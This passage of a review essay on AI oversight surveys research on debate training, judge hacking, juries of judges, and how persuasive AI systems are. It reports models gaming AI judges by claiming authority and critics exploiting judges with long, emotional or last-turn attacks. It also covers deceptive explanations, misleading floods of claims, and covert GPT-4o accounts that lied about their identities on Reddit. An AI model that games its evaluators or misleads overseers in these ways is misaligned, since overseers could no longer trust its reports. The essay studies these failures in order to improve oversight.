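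The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people with little time became better at judging them. But accuracy rose less than when the researchers trained a model for correctness alone, a gap they called a "legibility tax". People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions.

This method needs the correct answers to train the checker and to decide which solutions to reward in each role. Without them, a developer could still reward solutions that convinced the checker, but couldn't tell whether this was training the helpful role or the sneaky one.

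### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train systems when nobody has the correct answers. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on reading comprehension questions.

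The largest test so far is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training in which the judge is an AI model ("AIF" stands for "AI feedback"). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

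In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic wrote up to 50, 100 or 150 words about the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. The same model played both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

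Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Its gain of two points over the baseline is small, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistics overstate the certainty of that gain because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

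They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the invented example. The solver learned to claim authority and to write as if it were another participant in the judging, and the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

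Gentler training may explain part of this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps.

Other evidence suggests the critic does help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, debate still protected it better than the baseline did, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic stopped accuracy from falling as they chose among more solutions. Training or selecting a better critic may matter less, since choosing the best of several critiques gave no statistically significant improvement.

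Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver to write its solution in short numbered steps. They expected this to make the judge's task easier, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

The model's behaviour also depended more on rewards than on instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but after training the solvers gave correct ones because that was an easier way to win. They told some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but these became as adversarial as the critics told to attack. An instruction not to mislead the judge may therefore have little lasting effect if misleading the judge earns a reward.

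Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, suggest that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. One reason may be that the same exploit can work on many questions, such as both algebra and geometry problems, while a method for solving one kind may not help with the other. When training used a fifth of the problems, the baseline solver's ability to win approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did in the run with correct answers.

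### Critics that exploit the judge

Rewarding a critic for defeating the solver also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critics wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. A word limit stops this exploit, but a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake to the judge.

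Critics behaved similarly in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated difficult competition mathematics problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Solvers became more accurate when trained with debate than with consultancy, but less accurate than when trained with the correct answers as the reward.

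The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, they sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

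Solvers kept improving while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge at first approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time. A harsh critic then reduces these approval rates to 30% and 10%, so the verdicts are right only 60% of the time. But a correct solution still receives three times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct solutions.

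This makes debate more promising as a training method than as a way to check a particular answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only the solver's first response after training and discard the debate, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the solver improves. The critic's lies would matter a great deal to a person who had to approve one dangerous plan, because a verdict that is right 60% of the time would be almost no help in deciding.

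Wells and colleagues ran each training method with only one random seed, and say they put more effort into the debate instructions than the consultancy instructions. Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. They also note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, unlike a human judge and a superhuman AI system.

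### Why a jury might be harder to exploit

In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues argued that judges' systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris's group urgently called for solutions and proposed diverse juries as one. Carro and colleagues also report that Irving, who discussed systematic human error in 2025, suggested that debates have several judges.

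In theory, an exploit that works on one judge may not work on another. Suppose a jury of seven judges decides by majority, each judge wrongly accepts 10% of the arguments for a false conclusion, and the judges' weaknesses are unrelated. The jury then accepts only about one such argument in 370. A debater who tries 20 arguments has an 88% chance of finding one that works on a single judge, but a 5% chance of finding one that works on the jury.

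A jury makes exploits harder to find but does not eliminate them. A debater who can try 1,000 arguments still beats the jury about 93% of the time, and training involves far more attempts than that.

The jury also protects much less if its members share a weakness. If half of the arguments that persuade each juror persuade all of them, about 5% of false arguments succeed however many jurors there are. In 20 attempts, at least one succeeds about 64% of the time.

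*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how correlated errors affect a vote. It implies that *K* jurors whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth only

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

independent jurors. With a correlation of 0.5, seven jurors are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of jurors is worth more than two. In that study's own tests, the best jury of three models beat the best single model by just 0.06 percentage points.

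Choosing jurors from different companies or countries may remove weaknesses that come from their particular training or upbringing. But if the debater is more capable than all of the jurors, they still share that limit. Adding people to a human jury can't remove it when the debater understands something no human does. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, and found that the judges tended to miss the shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

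### When the judge shares the bias

An opponent can counter an exploit by pointing it out if the judge can then check the point and disregard the trick. For example, if the opponent says a quotation is invented, the judge can look it up. But some biases also affect how the judge evaluates the warning. A judge who overrates confident speakers may ignore a hesitant opponent who points out this bias.

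Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggest that identifying the truth is easier than getting a judge to accept it. They trained a critic with rewards based on the correct answers, which the critic never saw. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They don't know whether the votes were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or the judge's verdicts were too hard to change.

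Debate should be less vulnerable to biases that either side can exploit. If a judge favours emphatic language and both debaters use it equally well, the advantage cancels out and the judge can still decide based on the evidence. The rules can also limit such advantages, as the word limit did.

A bias towards a particular answer doesn't cancel out. Suppose a judge starts undecided about whether a plan is safe. The honest debater's evidence should multiply the odds that the plan is dangerous by 10, but the judge wants to go ahead, which multiplies the odds that it is safe by 20. The judge ends up about 67% confident that a dangerous plan is safe. If a warning about the bias reduces its factor from 20 to 5, the judge instead becomes about 67% confident that the plan is dangerous. If the judge doesn't believe the warning, the honest debater has no further remedy within the debate.

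The opponent in a debate may share the judge's bias and so fail to object to an error. *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that a critic from the same model family as the judge might systematically miss the same errors. A critic from a different family might raise different objections.

*Can we trust the judge* proposes measuring human bias and including it when training debaters, so that researchers can see how judges fail. One of its tools is signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones from their readiness to say "true". A harsh critic might make a judge reject nearly everything without reducing that ability, and researchers could correct for this by adjusting the judge's threshold. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help if the judge could no longer tell a sound argument from an exploit.

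Measuring either problem requires questions with known answers. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a weak judge and using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal exploits that fool only the weak judge, but not a bias that both models share.

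## 2025 and 2026: how persuasive AI systems are, and whether truth matters to it

Training on approval can make a model persuasive by accident. Other researchers have told AI systems to change people's minds, with no opposing debater, and measured how well they did it. Most of these studies deal with political opinions, which have no agreed correct answer, so they measure how far AI systems can move people but not whether they move them away from the truth. A smaller group of studies uses claims that researchers know to be true or false, and only these help a judge decide how strongly being convinced by an AI suggests that its claim is true.

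### Changing people's opinions

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in text conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, they moved about 9 points towards the model's position compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed about two fifths of the effect.

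Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main stage of training. Tailoring the argument to a person's views and background, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

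The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. That basic instruction still worked better than two taken from persuasion research, which were to present the issue in terms of the person's moral values and to use "deep canvassing", a technique that relies on sympathetic listening.

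Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the factual claims in each conversation, meaning those a fact-checker could look up. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. So when told to use facts, it made about twice as many accurate claims but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

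The researchers estimated that a system combining all the methods that worked would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. In the conversations closest to that design, nearly 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

This doesn't show that the falsehoods were what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may make inaccurate claims because it runs out of good facts.

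### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could beat people who persuade professionally or in competitions, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for a £1,000 top prize.

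Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool and tried again. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed what that AI would have said at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 such people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
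| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 debaters and laypeople had an estimated effect above the AI average. The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

But a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. So Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems that had to write at the debaters' speed and length. Their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. They also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and listeners rated their arguments as much weaker and reported learning much less.

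This suggests that the AI systems' advantage came largely from giving more information, and that their individual messages were about as persuasive as a very good debater's. There is no sign here of the incomprehensible manipulation that Yudkowsky expected from a superintelligence.

The researchers cut speed, length and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. Listeners may have resisted better because they had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. However, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener, or that listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign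 of a strong case.

### Why checking one claim at a time isn't enough

Conversations in this study typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one every 23 seconds. If each claim takes two minutes to look up, checking them all takes about an hour and a quarter. In practice, a participant could therefore check few of them, even though a fact-checker could settle most.

If 11 of the 37 claims are false, a listener who looks up five at random has an 85% chance of finding at least one false claim. But after throwing out that claim, the listener still has 36 others supporting the same conclusion. The debate theorists wanted arguments with this kind of stability, but here it helps the persuader.

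A large number of claims can mislead even if every claim is true. Suppose hundreds of facts are relevant to a policy, half in its favour and half against. Each fact in its favour is weak evidence, multiplying the odds that the policy is good by 1.1. A listener who starts at 50% confidence and treats each of these favourable facts as separate evidence will be 76% confident after hearing 12 of them and 97% confident after 37.

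The listener checked every claim and gave each a reasonable weight, but ignored how the facts were selected. A persuader who could have found 37 facts for either side would have presented a list like this whether or not the policy was good, so the listener should still put the odds that it is good at 50%. The conference organizer made the same mistake after reading about thirty speakers without clashes.

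The listener could correct it by asking what a fair sample of the facts would look like, or by hearing from someone with a reason to find the other 37. A word limit might also help, judging by the experiment with slower AI systems, but it only brings the persuader down to the level of a champion debater. It would also make complicated things harder for an honest system to explain.

### Persuading people of false answers

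Opinion studies can't show how often a convinced person is right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz. Each question had two answers, and people earned money for choosing the right one. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

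A second study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions. The last column of the table shows how often people who agreed with the persuader were right. It is calculated from the other figures, assuming the persuader argued for the right answer half the time.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Chance of being right after agreeing |
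|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 66% |

When people agreed with the persuader, they were right 65% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but slightly worse than when they answered without anyone talking to them.

Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood. The drop was larger because people started out right 70% of the time, which left many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Claude reduced wrong answers by about 41% when it was truthful and right answers by about 22% when it was deceptive. By this measure, truth was about 1.9 times as persuasive as falsehood, compared with 2.4 times for the human persuaders and 1.4 times for DeepSeek.

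So truth has an advantage, but perhaps a smaller one when the persuader is an AI system. The differences between these ratios could be due to chance, and DeepSeek was tested on different questions. The ratio of about 1.5 from the COVID-19 experiment is in the same range.

People also learned to resist Claude's wrong answers during the quiz. Their agreement with those answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their agreement with its right answers barely changed. After Claude argued for an answer that a person was confident was wrong, their agreement with its later answers fell from 73% to 60%. This is Goldman's track-record method, and it worked because Claude couldn't choose which questions to lie about.

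Liu and colleagues suspect that confident language gave Claude part of its advantage, because Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the humans did. But in the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans and still won. So warning people about overconfident language probably wouldn't protect them.

### Explanations for false verdicts

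A judge of AI work usually gets reasons along with an answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of those reasons. In the experiment, 1,192 Americans rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating.

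A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. People who said they knew a lot about the subject of a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

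Danry and colleagues also found, in a comparison they hadn't planned, that deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones did. They conclude that deception is more persuasive, but the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who starts by rating a true headline at 4 can go up only one point when an honest system agrees, but can go down three when a deceptive system disagrees.

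A more useful finding for judges is that people believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, after reading explanations that wouldn't have supported the verdict even if true. So people noticed at least some bad inferences. They had more trouble with false explanations that would have justified the verdict if true.

The answer key isn't completely reliable, though. One of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. The example comes from the trivia half of the experiment, so it doesn't affect the main results, but it raises doubts about how carefully the team checked its material.

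### Conspiracy theories and true evidence

AI systems can also change beliefs that people have held for years. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the conversations reduced their belief by 20% and that the effect was still there two months later. Earlier attempts had mostly achieved much less.

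The AI system may not have needed the truth on its side to win. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues published a preprint called *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. If the same kind of conversation can work in both directions, someone whose mind it changes can't infer from the change alone that the new belief is true.

Danry and colleagues point out that a deceptive explanation can also connect correct facts in a misleading way. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) is about the same danger when the listeners are AI agents, which matters wherever a model is the judge.

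How much truth matters probably depends on what the listener already knows. Truth had a clear advantage in the quiz, where people knew most of the answers. In the policy conversations, listeners could rarely tell whether a claim was accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

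The two studies differ in other ways, so this explanation is partly a guess. If it is right, being true will help an argument least on the questions where people most need a superhuman adviser, because they know least about those questions.

### Outside the laboratory

Several writers doubt that these results say much about real life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a dramatic one.

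Linch, who wrote the article for the research organisation Forethought, considers persuasion more broadly, including building relationships, holding attention and influencing crowds. Linch guesses that current AI systems are better at persuasion in this sense than the median person but worse than the median professional. Linch accepts that AI systems win in the experiments but gives more weight to how little influence they seem to have elsewhere.

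One of Linch's examples is a test in the 2026 study in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Linch points out that people may behave differently when more than a pound is at stake.

Linch also says experiments might underestimate how persuasive AI systems are, because ethics rules normally prevent researchers from testing deceptive methods that a propagandist or a misaligned AI system could use. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts made false claims about themselves, such as being a trauma counsellor, and did better than about 98% of users. Paid raters working for OpenAI had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th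 percentile.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

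This is fairly weak evidence about the persuasion that the experiments measured, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things affect elections and polling errors. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied shifted by the 13 points seen in the laboratory, the average shift across all the voters texted would be about a fifth of a point.

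He also notes that OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations found none with any real audience. That report dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer models. The most successful covert campaigns are also the least likely to appear in such a report.

Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either the AI systems or the humans on donations.

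The sceptics make a good case that chatbots haven't taken over politics, but their main argument is about attention, which matters less for AI oversight. An AI system that reports to a human overseer already has the overseer's attention, because reading its explanations is part of the job. The fact that persuasion fades within months also helps little if the overseer has to decide the same day whether to approve a dangerous plan.

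### A judge with time, tools and an opponent

The experiments are also a poor guide to oversight because they probably overstate how easily an overseer would be misled. Most participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. The questions in the policy studies had no right answer, and moving 13 points on a scale of agreement is much less than accepting a conclusion and acting on it, since someone who moves from 30 to 43 still disagrees.

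The participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz also weren't allowed to search the web or use AI assistants. This restriction was necessary to measure persuasion, but it removed the obvious defence. Tools might not have helped them, since the people Recchia and colleagues studied became more confident in wrong answers after researching them online. But those people were working alone, with nobody pointing out what to look for.

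None of these participants heard from an opposing adviser, either. The persuader could choose 37 facts, and nobody would mention the ones it left out. Debate experiments give some reason to expect an opponent to help, but most of them used much shorter arguments. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving both sides the most persuasive systems available and no length limit. The two lists of facts might offset each other, or they might overwhelm the judge.

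Knowledge seems to help a little. In the 2026 study, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public who rated their own interest and knowledge, not specialists reviewing work in their field.

A better test for oversight would use specialists and a question they can't answer right away. Researchers would pick a conclusion at random from a set of true and false ones, and an AI system would argue for it. The specialists would have a week, their usual tools and a second AI system arguing the other side. The researchers would compare how often the specialists accepted true conclusions with how often they accepted false ones. If the specialists accepted 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, their accepting a conclusion would multiply the odds that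 it was true by nine. The quiz-takers' agreement with Claude multiplied the odds by only about 1.8, but they had little time, no tools and no one to argue the other side.
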